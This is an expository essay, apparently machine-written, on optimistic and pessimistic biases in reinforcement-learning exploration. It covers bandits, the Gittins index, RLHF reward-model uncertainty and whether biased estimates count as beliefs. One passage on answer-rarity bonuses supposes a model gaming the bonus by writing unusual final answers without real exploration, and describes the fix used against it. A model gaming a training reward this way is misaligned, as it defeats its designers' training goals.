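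The variance rule can be too pessimistic when the scores are far from normally distributed. Suppose eight reward models score an answer 3 and two score it 0. The mean is 2.4 and the variance is 1.44. With β = 0.25, the variance rule gives −0.48, which is lower than any model's score, while the exact formula gives 0.40. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule for small groups of models, because the shape of the distribution is hard to estimate from a few scores. Even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71% with five models. The formula clarifies what each rule assumes, but Hahami and colleagues ran no experiments on real reward models to test which rule works best.

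### Bonuses for rare final answers

Optimism is useful when a language model learns to solve problems whose answers a program can check. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) found that as a model concentrates on answers that work for some questions, it also produces fewer different answers to questions it has not yet solved. By the end of training, it had solved fewer training questions than the untrained model did with the same number of samples.

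Counting how often the model has written each text would be useless, since it almost never writes a long text twice. But the untrained models gave fewer than 50 different final answers per question on average, even with many samples. Song and colleagues therefore count final answers and add a bonus proportional to

1/√N

where N is how often the model has given that final answer to that question. This bonus follows the same principle as UCB1's.

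A model could exploit the bonus by keeping its usual reasoning and writing an unusual number at the end, earning a bonus for every new number without exploring any new way to solve the problem. Song and colleagues prevent this by leaving the final answer out of the training update. The update can make a line of reasoning more likely if it led to a rare answer, but it cannot directly make the model more likely to write that answer after the same reasoning.

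The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base, with 7,500 easier mathematics questions and 3,840 of medium difficulty. The plain bonus helped both models solve more training questions, but only Llama trained on the easier questions improved significantly on new ones.

One reason may be that the program always gives a particular answer the same verdict. A slot machine that fails once may still be the best one, but a wrong answer will be wrong on every try. After four tries, the plain bonus for repeating that answer is still half its original size. Song and colleagues think these repeats hurt the model on new questions.

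They therefore subtracted a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, the bonus is positive for answers the model has given fewer than four times and negative for answers it has given more than four times. When every answer in a batch is correct, the model gets no bonus or penalty, because otherwise training would push it away from correct answers it had given often. Another version penalises repeated answers within the current batch, so that the finished model still gives varied answers.

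Both versions did better than ordinary training on nearly all measures. Song and colleagues averaged the results over four test sets and three random seeds, and measured how often at least one of up to 32 attempts was correct. Early in training, Qwen with the constant did slightly worse with one attempt but much better with 32.

### Bonuses that fail to encourage exploration

Optimism can also help in online preference learning, where the language model produces answers, people compare them, and designers update the reward model before the next round. Ordinary training relies on chance to produce new kinds of answers. If the best answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000, it has about a 10% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 samples.

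Several methods try to fix this by training the reward model to fit the comparisons while adding a bonus for reward estimates that raise the highest achievable value of the language model's objective. This resembles UCRL2, which plans in the most favourable model that fits the data.

Li, Oh and Li (2025) argue in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* that this approach does not produce optimism. They prove that, with the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model, training with the bonus leads to the same policies as training without it. Adding 100 points to every answer's score shows how this can happen. The best achievable value rises by 100, so the bonus rises too, but the differences between answers and the best policy stay the same. An exploration bonus has to raise the scores of unfamiliar answers relative to familiar ones.

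Other penalties make the problem worse. If the designer measures relative entropy in the opposite direction, the exploration bonus is highest when the language model is identical to the reference model, so it discourages exploration.

Li and colleagues propose a bonus that depends directly on how likely the reference model is to give each answer, and that encourages unlikely answers more strongly. They report that the model sampled these answers more often and generally did better than with ordinary online training. Their most successful version also outperformed several earlier bonus methods. They describe the earlier bonuses as special cases of their own, so their criticism may apply more to the theory behind those methods than to every implementation.

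### When feedback arrives in time

The choice between adding a bonus for uncertainty and subtracting a penalty depends on whether new feedback will correct a mistake before it does harm. Song and colleagues can use a bonus because a program checks every answer during training, and a wrong answer wastes only a little computation. Yu and colleagues use a penalty because best-of-N sampling sends the chosen answer straight to the user.

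The feedback also has to come from outside the reward model. Reinforcement learning against a fixed reward model produces a constant stream of new scores, but they repeat the same errors. Gao and colleagues estimated what fresh comparisons would add. If designers divide the training into k rounds and collect new comparisons for each, their formula predicts that the final true score rises by

b × d × ln k

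This assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Four rounds would then add 1.39 × b × d. New comparisons would reduce the errors that grow as answers move away from the training data, but not errors from ordinary noise.

The same language model may need both optimistic and pessimistic reward estimates. An unfamiliar answer with a mean score of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5 is worth showing to a paid reviewer, whose judgment will improve the next reward model. When a patient asks about a drug dose, the familiar answer is the better choice, because a correction in the next round of training would come too late to help that patient.

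## When an agent with calibrated beliefs would do as well without the bias

Some of these biases compensate for an agent's limitations, while others serve a goal other than average reward. One way to tell them apart is to imagine an agent with calibrated beliefs and unlimited time to compute. If that agent would gain nothing from a bias, the bias compensates for something ordinary agents lack.

### One more play

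The gambler introduced at the beginning knows that machine A pays 0.55 coins per play on average. For machine B, the gambler has an even prior with a mean of 0.50. With a single play, A is the better choice. With two plays, the gambler can use the result of the first to choose the machine for the second.

Playing A twice earns 1.10 coins on average. If the gambler starts with B, it pays half the time. Its estimated payout then rises to 2/3, and the gambler plays it again. Otherwise the estimate falls to 1/3, and the gambler switches to A. The expected total is

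0.50 + ½ × 0.667 + ½ × 0.55 = 1.108

so it is slightly better to start with B. The gambler does this while correctly expecting B to pay less than A on the first play.

A greedy agent with the same beliefs plays A twice. It starts with B only if it overrates B by more than 0.05. With a constant bonus between 0.05 and 0.217, it acts as the planner does: it starts with B and switches to A after a failure. With a larger bonus, it stays with B after a failure and earns 1.00, less than with no bonus.

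If A paid x instead of 0.55, starting with B would earn 0.833 + x/2, and playing A twice would earn 2x. These are equal when x is 5/9, or about 0.556. This is B's break-even index over two plays, the highest known payout at which B is still worth trying first. The right bonus depends on how many plays are left, since the index is 0.50 with one play and 13/22, or about 0.591, with three.

### The worth of free information

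Suppose the gambler has one play, but can first watch someone else play B once. The expected payout rises from 0.55 to 0.608, so the observation is worth 0.058 coins. With two plays, the gambler can get the same information by starting with B, which gives up 0.05 coins on the first play. The difference, 0.008 coins, is the gain from starting with B.

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected reward of an agent that updates by Bayes' rule and then takes the best action. For each thing the agent might learn, the action it then picks is at least as good, given that knowledge, as the one it would have picked in ignorance. Averaging over everything it might learn gives

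E[ maxₐ E(reward | a, e) ] ≥ maxₐ E(reward | a)

where a is an action and e is the new evidence. The two sides are equal if no evidence could change the choice. If A paid 0.70, watching B once would be worth nothing, because a success would raise B's estimate only to 0.667.

In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) identifies a 1931 paper by Hosiasson as a neglected forerunner of this argument. Ramsey (1990) also proved the result in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, a note that stayed unpublished for decades.

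The theorem has conditions, and *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* argues that the general claim is false without them. One condition is that observing must not change the payoffs. If B's owner lowered its payout whenever someone watched, the gambler might do better not to watch. Wheeler reports that Bayesians generally hold that supposed exceptions involve a hidden downside to learning, which the agent should weigh like any other downside. In bandit problems the downside is explicit, because the agent gives up reward to get information.

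### The Gittins index

In 1974 John Gittins and David Jones found an exact way to weigh this cost when the number of plays is unlimited and future rewards are discounted. Russo (2019), in *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices*, explains their method by supposing that the agent pays a fixed tax each time it plays one machine and can stop for good at any time. The machine's Gittins index is the highest tax at which it is still worth starting to play.

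For machine B, the index is about 0.70 with a discount factor of 0.9 and 0.87 with a discount factor of 0.99. A's payout is known, so its index is 0.55 in both cases. An agent that always plays the machine with the highest index earns the most it can on average. B's index is well above its expected payout of 0.50, but the agent calculates it entirely from calibrated beliefs.

The index greatly reduces the computation needed. With ten machines and 100 plays, there are about 5 × 10²¹ possible records of successes and failures, and a direct plan would have to cover them all. The index is calculated for each machine separately, and one machine has only 5,151 possible records of up to 100 plays. *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (2015) gives indices for a discount factor of 0.99, calculated by looking 750 plays ahead, by which point a reward is discounted to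 about 0.05% of its original value.

This shortcut requires that playing one machine reveals nothing about the others, and that a machine stays unchanged while the agent plays elsewhere. *The Gittins Index* (2025), a tutorial, reports that the index still gives strong policies in various harder problems, but the proof of optimality no longer applies.

Russo also shows how closely the index resembles an upper confidence bound. If payoffs and beliefs follow normal distributions, then as the discount factor γ approaches 1, the index approaches

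mean + z × standard deviation

where z is the point that a standard normal variable stays below with probability γ. With γ at 0.99, z is 2.33, so a patient agent rates each machine at about the 99th percentile of what it might pay. An optimistic bonus is therefore roughly what exact planning would produce for such an agent.

The match is poor for less patient agents. Russo warns that confidence bounds don't properly account for the horizon or the noise in the rewards, so they can lead to wasteful exploration. On the gambler's last play, B's 99th percentile is still 0.99, and an agent that relied on it would choose B and lose 0.05. The planner chooses A because B's break-even index on that play is 0.50.

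### Planning over beliefs

When actions also lead to new states, the agent can still plan exactly in principle, by treating its own beliefs as part of the state. This is called Bayes-adaptive planning. If s is the state of the environment and b the agent's beliefs, the value to solve for is

V(s, b) = maxₐ [ expected reward + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) V(s′, b′) ]

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and b′ stands for the beliefs the agent would hold after seeing the result. A greedy agent in effect solves the same equation with b in place of b′, as though it would never learn anything more. The worth of learning is already inside the equation, so there is nothing for a bonus to add.

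Planning over beliefs is hard because the number of possible beliefs grows with every state, action and step. In *A Bayesian Sampling Approach to Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Asmuth, Li and colleagues (2012) call such planning desirable but generally intractable, and use optimism as a substitute. Their algorithm, BOSS, draws several models from the posterior, then plans as if it could choose, in each state, both an action and the sampled model that determines where the action leads. With enough samples, at least one model is very likely to be as favourable as the true one, which proofs for optimistic agents require.

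One experiment tested BOSS on a chain of five states. One action moves the agent along the chain and gives a reward of 10 each time the agent takes it at the far end. The other returns the agent to the start and gives a reward of 2. A fifth of the time, the two actions' outcomes swap. The agents began with different amounts of knowledge about these swaps. The table shows their average total reward over 1,000 steps. The best policy gets 3,677.

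| Agent | Knows there is one slip rate | Knows there is one rate per action | Knows neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate Bayes-adaptive planner | 3,650 | 3,648 | 1,754 |
| Greedy | 3,642 | 3,257 | 3,078 |
| BOSS | 3,657 | 3,651 | 3,003 |

In the middle column, optimism did as well as looking ahead, and both beat the greedy agent. In the last column, the planner had too many unknowns to finish its analysis and did far worse than the agents that didn't attempt one. But BOSS did no better there than the greedy agent, while posterior sampling scored 3,158. With standard errors of 20 to 50 points, the experiment supports optimism as a replacement for planning that takes less computation, but not as the best one.

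### When the optimal agent stops looking

A Bayes-optimal agent explores only while it expects exploring to increase its total discounted reward, so it may give up on the better option. With a discount factor of 0.9, the gambler's best plan is to start with B. If the first play fails, B's index drops to about 0.50, below A's 0.55, and the gambler never plays B again. Under the even prior, there is a 10% chance that B is the better machine and the gambler abandons it after one play.

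Economists call this incomplete learning. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, trace it to Michael Rothschild's 1974 study of a seller who does not know how demand depends on price. Rothschild showed that if the seller chooses from a finite list of prices, they may never learn this, even when they follow the optimal policy. In 1984 Andrew McLennan extended the result to a continuous range of prices, where the seller can end up at a price that gives them no new information.

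One of Harrison and colleagues' examples shows how that can happen. At price p, a customer buys with probability 1.4 − 0.9p under one account of demand and 0.8 − 0.3p under the other, so the best prices are 0.78 and 1.33 respectively. At a price of 1, half the customers buy under either account, so sales at that price don't help the seller tell which account is true. A greedy seller who gives the second account a probability of 2/3 will charge exactly 1 and never change that belief. Compared with charging the best price, the seller earns an average of 0.044 less per customer if the first account is true and 0.033 less if the second is.

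The greedy seller errs by not looking far enough ahead. McLennan's seller plans perfectly but discounts future profits, and for some pairs of demand curves it can also settle on the uninformative price. That choice is not a mistake, because experiments would lose more now than their discounted future gains are worth. Both sellers do badly when judged by long-run regret, because they keep losing profit on every customer. But a designer who cares about the distant future can give the agent a discount factor closer to 1 instead of biasing its estimates.

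Harrison and colleagues found an even simpler remedy, which is to modify the greedy policy so that it avoids uninformative prices. A seller who does this learns the true demand curve exponentially fast. They proposed two versions, and in both the expected total loss stays below a fixed limit however many customers arrive. Both did so well in simulations that they saw no practical point in looking for the exact optimum. However, they assumed only two possible demand curves, which makes uninformative prices easy to identify.

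### When the prior is the problem

"Optimal" here means optimal under the agent's own prior. Suppose the gambler wrongly believes that B pays about 0.30, as firmly as if he had played it a hundred times. Even with a discount factor of 0.99, the best plan under that belief is never to play B, though B might really pay 0.90.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, took this to its extreme with AIXI, a theoretical agent that gives some prior probability to every environment a computer could simulate. They built a "dogmatic" prior around an arbitrary policy. Most of its weight goes to an environment that looks normal as long as the agent follows that policy, but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. The rest goes to an ordinary mixture of environments, which gets a small weight ε for every 1 given to the first environment.

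While the agent keeps to the policy, both parts predict the same observations, so no evidence can shift the ratio. If values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05, the agent expects at most 0.05/1.05, or about 0.048, from any departure. It therefore follows the policy for as long as it expects more than 0.05 from doing so. Its predictions about what it will see may be excellent throughout, and checking them against its experience would not expose the mistaken fear, because that fear concerns actions it never takes.

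Leike and Hutter show that, for an agent with a fixed lifetime, every policy is the only optimal one under some prior. That weakens Bayes-optimality as a standard, though nobody would choose a dogmatic prior by accident. As remedies, they mention making the agent explore more than its prior recommends or making it optimistic. An optimistic agent would try the forbidden action because the action would yield more reward in some environment the agent still considers possible. If the fear were justified, the agent would be trapped, like the one that opened the locking door.

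Many optimistic rules, such as UCB1, need no prior, so their guarantees don't depend on one being right. The exactly optimal Bayesian agent does better on average if its prior is right, but has no such guarantee if the prior is wrong. BOSS is optimistic, but its guarantee assumes that the environment was drawn from its prior.

### When early rewards count more

These prior-free guarantees mostly concern the long run. Francetich and Kreps (2019), in *Choosing a Good Toolkit, II*, tested what happens when early rewards count more. Each day, their agent rents any set of four tools and earns the value of the best one, minus the rent. A tool rents for 2 or 3 and is worth about 15 on days when it is useful and about 1 on other days. The agent learns mainly through renting a tool how often that tool is useful. Because the sets overlap, the Gittins index does not apply.

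They compared six rules that update a prior by Bayes' rule in twelve settings, with discount factors from 0.9 to 0.99, and ran each setting 10,000 times. Thompson sampling and a Bayesian form of upper confidence bounds usually ended up with the best set of tools. But both did badly early on, and their overall results were mediocre or worse with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.96.

An agent following the optimistic rule finds the most favourable hypothesis that is still plausible and picks the tools that would be best if it were true, without considering how they would do if it were false. Francetich and Kreps also tried a version in which the agent considers the same sets of tools but picks the set with the highest expected reward. This version earned more than the original in eleven of the twelve settings.

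A rule that looks one step ahead came first or second in all twelve cases. It chooses as though the agent could learn from today's tools and then had to keep one set forever. When each tool rented for 3 and exactly one was useful each day, this rule earned 6.01 per day at a discount factor of 0.99, while the greedy rule earned 5.76. When the rent was 2, the greedy rule did just as well, at 8.13. Renting all four tools was usually the best choice for the day at that price, so the greedy agent observed them all anyway.

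Looking only one step ahead can also miss options worth trying. If machine A paid 0.70, a single success would not raise B's estimated payoff above that, so the rule would not try B, however patient the agent. With a discount factor of 0.99, B's index is 0.87, so the exact planner tries it. Looking two steps ahead would help, but Francetich and Kreps could not run that version even with four tools. The one-step rule had already raised the time for their longest simulation from about 7 hours to 48.

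They also drew the true state of affairs from the agent's own prior, which favours every Bayesian rule, and they warn that such rules may be disastrous if the prior is badly wrong. For comparison, they ran a rule with no prior, which they call "robust in its mediocrity". It rents all the tools for a fixed number of days and then decides based on the averages.

### What each bias makes up for

The cases can now be sorted by the fault or aim behind them.

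| Reason for the bias | Examples | Remedy without bias | What the remedy requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short look-ahead | Bonuses in UCB1, R-MAX and UCBVI | Planning over beliefs, or the Gittins index | A prior, and a small or special problem |
| Choosing the highest of several noisy estimates | Clipped double Q-learning | Bayesian shrinkage, or more accurate estimates | Knowledge of how large the errors are, or better training |
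| Errors that feedback will not correct | Pessimism on fixed data, cautious reward models | New data, or planning over a posterior | Access to the real environment, or a good prior |
| Noisy choice | Learning faster from good surprises | More precise choice | Control over the noise |
| An untrustworthy prior | Optimism over a class of environments | Exploration on a schedule | Tries spent on poor options, and no traps |
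| A worst-case standard | Robust planning | None in general | |

A method can have more than one justification. For example, a penalty on a reward model's scores guards against picking an option because noise raised its score, and against faults that further training on the same scores would never reveal.

Feedback can leave errors uncorrected even when the agent can collect its own data. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proves that learners who take fewer samples of options they think inferior will underrate those options on average, even if they never avoid them completely. Suppose an option pays half the time. A learner tries it once, then three more times if it paid but only once more if it failed. The share of tries that paid will average 0.625 in the first case and 0.25 in the second, or 0.44 across both, which is below the true rate of 0.50.

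An agent with the right prior can correct this. Its estimates stay accurate on average over the machines it might face, however it decides when to sample. But to return to a good machine it has abandoned, the agent also has to look ahead or get a bonus.

An agent learning from fixed data has no future observations to plan for, unless it can still adapt once it is in use, as NEUBAY does. A calibrated agent that must commit to one option takes the one with the highest posterior mean. Pessimism improves on this only when the prior is wrong or the aim is something other than average reward. Xiao and colleagues found no clear advantage for pessimism even when measured by worst-case regret. A designer who knows that competent people produced the data can put this into the prior by assuming that rarely chosen options are probably worse. The agent would then stay close to the data without deliberately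 underestimating values, but the data may never show whether the assumption was right.

Making a program's choices less noisy is easy, though it also removes whatever exploration the noise provided. The noise in people's choices is harder to reduce, so unequal learning rates may be a useful adjustment for them.

A robust planner has no decision-calibrated forecast that it could use without adjustment. It may have only a range for the risky route's probability of success, such as 0.6 to 0.9, and no single estimate in that range will reproduce its preferences.

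Sunehag and Hutter (2011) explain why in *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning*. They prove that anyone who judges bets consistently is acting on some set of probabilities and maximising the expected reward. One of their conditions is that anyone who turns down a bet must accept its reverse. Suppose a bet wins 3 if the risky route succeeds and loses 7 if it fails. With a 0.6 chance of success, it loses 1 on average, so the robust planner turns it down. The reverse bet loses 2 on average if the chance is 0.9, so the planner turns that down too. But whatever the true chance is, at least one of the bets has an expected value of zero or more, so an agent that maximised average reward would have no reason to refuse both.

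## Whether the biased number is a belief

After 100 plays of machine A and four of machine B, A has averaged 0.55 coins per play and B 0.25. A UCB1 agent still plays B next, because it gives B an index of 1.774 and A an index of 0.855. A person who made that choice might well think B was the better machine. Whether the agent believes this depends on which of its numbers counts as its belief, a question with three main answers.

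### Belief and acceptance

On one account, the agent has no false belief. It believes that B has averaged 0.25 over only four plays, which is weak evidence, and it adds the bonus only when choosing what to play.

People do something similar. In 1992 the philosopher Michael Bratman described someone deciding whether to build all of a project now or only its first stage. Each subcontractor has given a range of costs, and the planner assumes each cost will be at the top of its range. If they had to bet on the total cost, they would name a lower figure. Bratman calls this planning assumption acceptance. What a person accepts can change with the stakes of a decision, while belief depends on the evidence and stays the same from one decision to the next.

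L. Jonathan Cohen made a similar distinction in the same year. For him, accepting a claim means adopting a policy of using it as a premise, while believing it means being disposed to feel that it is true, "whether or not one is willing to act, speak, or reason accordingly" (quoted in Schwitzgebel 2017, *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*).

There is little reason to think that a bandit program feels anything, so by Cohen's definition it probably has no beliefs. But a defender of this account can define a program's belief by its function, as the number that the program computes from evidence and could use for any purpose. UCB1's average fits that definition, but its index does not, because the index for one machine rises when the agent plays other machines, even though the agent learns nothing about that machine by doing so. If B stays at four plays while the total goes from 104 to 1,000,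 B's index rises from 1.77 to 2.11.

### Belief as a way of acting

Schwitzgebel rejects Cohen's view. His main example is Daniel, a graduate student who sincerely says that low-wage workers deserve as much respect as well-paid professionals. Daniel feels no doubt, but he defers to doctors and engineers and condescends to the man who clears his table. Schwitzgebel argues that full belief requires a person to act and react accordingly, so he considers Daniel an in-between case. In a blog post about skeptics who claim to suspend all belief, Schwitzgebel points out that they would still leap out of the way of a runaway carriage. On his account, being disposed to leap is part of believing that the carriage is coming.

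By this standard, an R-MAX agent can plausibly be said to believe that an untried door leads to the highest possible reward forever. It will walk 15 unrewarded steps to reach the door, and it relies on the door's assumed value in all its plans. The UCB1 agent is more like Daniel. It plays B as if B were better, but a designer who wanted a forecast could read off 0.25.

Schwitzgebel defends his definition partly on practical grounds. When the facts don't settle how to classify something, he thinks people should choose the classification that draws attention to what matters, which for human belief is how someone lives. The same reasoning gives a less definite answer for programs, because a designer should look at an R-MAX agent's optimistic model to predict where it will go, but at its records to find out what it has learned.

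### A preference about uncertainty

Economists often treat caution as a preference. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described two urns, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and the other with 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever color wins. No single belief about the second urn explains this, because red and black would both need a probability below one half.

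In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler showed that someone whose preferences satisfy certain consistency conditions, which allow for this dislike of unknown odds, chooses as if they had a set of probabilities and judged each bet by the probability least favorable to it. If the chance of red in the second urn ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, a bet that pays one coin is worth 0.4 on either color. The same bet on the first urn is worth 0.5.

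The robust planner that refused both a bet on the risky route and the reverse bet fits this account well. It judged the first bet using a 0.6 chance of success and the second using 0.9. A planner that believed the route was dangerous would have used the same figure both times and accepted one of the bets.

An optimistic planner's estimates also depend on what it is rewarded for. In RiverSwim, UCRL2 favors models in which swimming right is easy, because the large reward is at the right end. If the designer moved that reward to the left end, the agent would favor different models without having learned anything new about the current. That counts against calling the optimistic model a belief. But it doesn't show that the agent has a preference for uncertainty, since its designer specified only reward as the objective.

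### Two tests

One test of whether a biased number is a belief is to look for an unbiased estimate elsewhere in the agent. Another is to ask whether the biased number could be true.

| Biased number | Unbiased estimate in the agent | Could the number be true? |
|---|---|---|
| UCB1's index of 1.77 for machine B | The average, 0.25 | No, payoffs stop at 1 |
| Offline pessimist's score of −0.36 for an option with one trial | The average, 1 | No, payoffs start at 0 |
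| R-MAX's value of 10 for a door after four failures | Only an unused record of the tries | Yes |
| Robust planner's 0.6 chance of success | The estimate of 0.8, but none if the planner has only a range | Yes |
| The lower of two critics' values in clipped double Q-learning | None | Yes |
| Conservative Q-learning's value of 2 for a policy that earns 10 | None | Yes |
| Value of 0.31, learned at unequal rates, for an option that pays 0.1 | None | Yes |

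Averaging the two critics in clipped double Q-learning doesn't remove the bias. Both learn from targets that contain the lower of the two estimates for the next state, so earlier underestimates affect both.

An agent with unequal learning rates stores only one number for each option. Suppose it learns four times as fast from good surprises as from bad ones. A designer who knew this could work back from a resting value Q to the true payout rate:

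p = Q / (Q + 4(1 − Q))

For Q = 0.31, the calculation gives 0.10, but the agent never does it and uses 0.31 for everything. If the agent has any belief about the option's payout rate, 0.31 is the only candidate. The same is true of the values in clipped double Q-learning and conservative Q-learning.

The second test is less informative because it can rule out one kind of belief but can't confirm any. An index of 1.77 is a correct upper limit, but it can't be a belief about B's average payoff, which can't exceed 1. After about 26 plays at the same average, the index has fallen to 0.86, which is a possible average payoff. But the agent still calculates and uses the index in the same way, so it would be strange to say that the agent acquired a belief when the index dropped below 1.

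Even the first test can depend on how one describes the agent. *Optimistic Exploration Even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (Rashid, Peng and colleagues, 2020) discusses an algorithm called UCB-H, which gives every untried action a stored value of H, the highest total reward possible in an episode. The first result completely replaces this value. The same algorithm can be described as storing 0 for every untried action and adding H to that value when choosing. The agent makes the same choices under both descriptions, but in the second an untried action has the lowest possible stored value instead of the highest.

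With neural networks, it makes a practical difference where the optimism sits. A designer can easily make a network's values start high, but training on familiar actions soon changes the values of unfamiliar ones too, in ways that are hard to control. Rashid and colleagues therefore keep the optimism outside the network, by adding

C / (N + 1)^M

to its value for an action, where N is the number of earlier tries and the designer sets C and M. In their simplest example, one action pays 0.1 and another pays 1. A greedy agent that starts both at 0 and happens to try the worse one first will repeat it forever. With C and M both at 1, the worse action scores at most 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 after one try, while the untried one scores 1, so the agent tries it.

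However, they also add the bonus to the targets the network learns from, so the network's values include bonuses from later states. Subtracting an action's own bonus therefore no longer leaves an unbiased estimate.

### Why choices alone may not decide

Suppose an observer watches a gambler who has one play left. The gambler chooses B, which has an expected payout of 0.50, over A, which pays 0.55. The gambler may have added a bonus of 0.06 to B's value when choosing, may believe that B pays 0.56, or may get 0.06 coins' worth of pleasure from trying something new. In each case, the gambler compares 0.56 with 0.55.

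More evidence helps a little in explaining the gambler's choice. If the gambler saw records of 10,000 plays of B by other people, averaging 0.50, a bonus for uncertainty should disappear and the gambler should play A. A gambler who enjoys novelty would still play B, but so would one who distrusted the records and still believed the 0.56 estimate.

Economists face this problem when they study investors. Christensen (2019), in *Dynamic Models with Robust Decision Makers*, considers someone who has a benchmark model of the economy but fears that it is wrong, and so plans for an unfavorable model near it. The unfavorable model comes from Hansen and Sargent's adversary, which pays a price θ for each unit of relative entropy. If growth in consumption is independent from year to year and normally distributed, and the investor values the logarithm of consumption, Christensen's formula reduces to

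planned average growth = μ − σ² / (θ(1 − β))

where μ is average growth in the benchmark model, σ is the standard deviation of growth and β is the investor's discount factor. With σ at 2% and β at 0.98, three quite different investors all plan for growth of 1%:

| Growth the investor expects | Price θ |
|---|---|
| 1% | infinite (complete trust in the model) |
| 2% | 2 |
| 3% | 1 |

The first investor is gloomy about growth, and the third is hopeful but very afraid of being wrong. An economist cannot tell them apart using data on growth and asset returns. Christensen proves that this problem is general, and that it remains even if the economist knows which unfavorable model the investor plans for. An economist who can determine the benchmark some other way, perhaps from surveys of forecasts, can estimate θ.

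Designers can inspect a program's code and memory, an advantage economists lack when they study people. This usually shows exactly where the bias enters. UCB-H is an exception, because its code fits equally well whether or not the biased number is described as a belief.

### Changing the goal instead of the belief

A designer can also make an agent with accurate beliefs explore by changing its reward function. In 2010 Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg separated the designer's measure of success, which they called fitness, from the reward the agent pursues. For a given agent, the optimal reward function is the one that leads to the highest average fitness over the environments the agent may face, and it can differ from the fitness function. In one of their simulated worlds, the agent increased its fitness only by eating food it found in boxes, but the best reward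 functions also rewarded it for opening boxes.

For example, suppose a greedy agent has two plays on the slot machines and accurately estimates B's average payout at 0.50, and the designer gives it an extra reward of 0.06 for its first play of B. It starts with B because 0.56 is more than the other machine's 0.55. It then plays as the planner with two plays did, so it brings in 1.108 coins on average instead of 1.10. Its estimates stay accurate, but its goal now differs slightly from its designer's.

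An agent that plans ahead gains nothing from the extra reward, since it would start with B anyway. With only one play, the extra reward would make it choose B and lose 0.05 coins. In related work from the same year, Sorg, Singh and Lewis argued that such rewards make up for an agent's limitations, and that an agent without limitations does best when its reward is the designer's own measure of success.

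### Believing in order to learn

Aronowitz (2021), in *Exploring by Believing*, argues that a less accurate belief can sometimes be rational even for someone who is after the truth. A person may have to choose between the most accurate belief given the present evidence and one that will help them learn more and be more accurate in the long run. She identifies the features of action that create the trade-off between exploring and exploiting, and argues that belief has all of them. If so, what it is rational to believe now depends partly on what one expects to do later. In her dissertation, *Rational Structures in Learning and Memory* (2018), she had already defended beliefs that go beyond the current evidence.

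Ye, in *It Can Be Rational to Change Priors*, gives a similar argument with numbers. Suppose a person thinks two hypotheses are equally likely, and measures inaccuracy by adding the squared errors of the two probabilities. At one half each, the inaccuracy is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 now and 0.5 later, for a total of 1. God offers to reveal the truth if the person first changes the probabilities to 1/3 and 2/3. The new probabilities have an inaccuracy of 8/9 if the first hypothesis is true and 2/9 if the second is, so their expected inaccuracy is 5/9 under the original probabilities. The inaccuracy falls to zero once God reveals the truth, so the expected total is 5/9 instead of 1.

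The change adds 1/18 to the inaccuracy now and removes 1/2 later. If God might break the promise and leave the person with the new probabilities, the change would still be worthwhile as long as the chance of learning the truth was above one in five.

Nobody gets such an offer, but Ye suggests two ways in which a changed belief could lead to new evidence. People are generally better at finding flaws in reasoning that goes against their beliefs, so someone who gives up a view may notice what was wrong with it more easily. A scientist who becomes confident in a theory may also be more motivated to run experiments on it. The argument fails when the evidence will be the same whatever one believes. An agent learning from a fixed dataset is in that position, so the argument doesn't support offline pessimism.

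One objection is that the scientist could explore by acting, running the experiment without believing the theory, just as UCB1 tries a machine while its stored average stays accurate. Ye credits Aronowitz with the reply that a person must sometimes really adopt the belief, because assuming or pretending would not provide the same motivation. The abstract of a talk at Washington University in St. Louis, also titled *Exploring by Believing*, bases the argument on a connection between what people believe and how they imagine. If people can't vividly imagine what would follow from a theory they reject, they may never think of the right experiment.

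Whether people must believe an optimistic estimate to act on it is a question for psychology, but a program doesn't have to. H-UCRL found how to swing the pendulum up by planning for the best outcome within its margin of error, while its ordinary prediction stayed unchanged.

Another objection is that people don't choose their beliefs. They can't simply decide to think a hypothesis is only one third likely. Ye answers that a standard of rationality doesn't have to assume direct control over beliefs, because people can take steps that gradually change how they judge evidence. Designers directly control a program's estimates, so the objection has little force for programs.

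Many philosophers would say that a belief should always fit the evidence. Ye replies that departures from the evidence should become rarer as an inquiry goes on and less remains to be learned. Exploration bonuses fade in this way, but the bias from unequal learning rates never does. Ye accepts that the argument may apply only to people who are not ideally rational, and defends it as advice on the second-best thing to do.

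Beliefs can also depart from present evidence without losing accuracy. In *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, Schwarz argues that people whose evidence gets worse over time should keep the beliefs their earlier evidence supported, because dropping those beliefs would foreseeably make these people less accurate. A program that has deleted its raw data but kept the averages is in a somewhat similar position, and resetting the averages would be foolish.

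### When the stated uncertainty is wrong

Whether or not the biased number is a belief, the guarantees for bonuses and penalties require the agent to be right about its own uncertainty. Suppose two machines pay out with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6, and the better one fails on its only trial while the worse one pays. A UCB1 agent returns to the better machine by the seventh play overall. If the designer cuts the bonus to a tenth, as though each machine had been played 100 times as often, the agent will usually take about 66 million plays to return.

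Pessimism can fail in the same way. The offline agent preferred option A to option B because A averaged 0.60 over 10,000 trials, while B had one success in one trial. Suppose a copying error enters B's trial in the log 100 times. B's margin of error then shrinks from 1.36 to 0.14, and its lower bound rises to 0.86, above A's 0.59. The agent now chooses B on the evidence of one trial, although its rule is as pessimistic as before.

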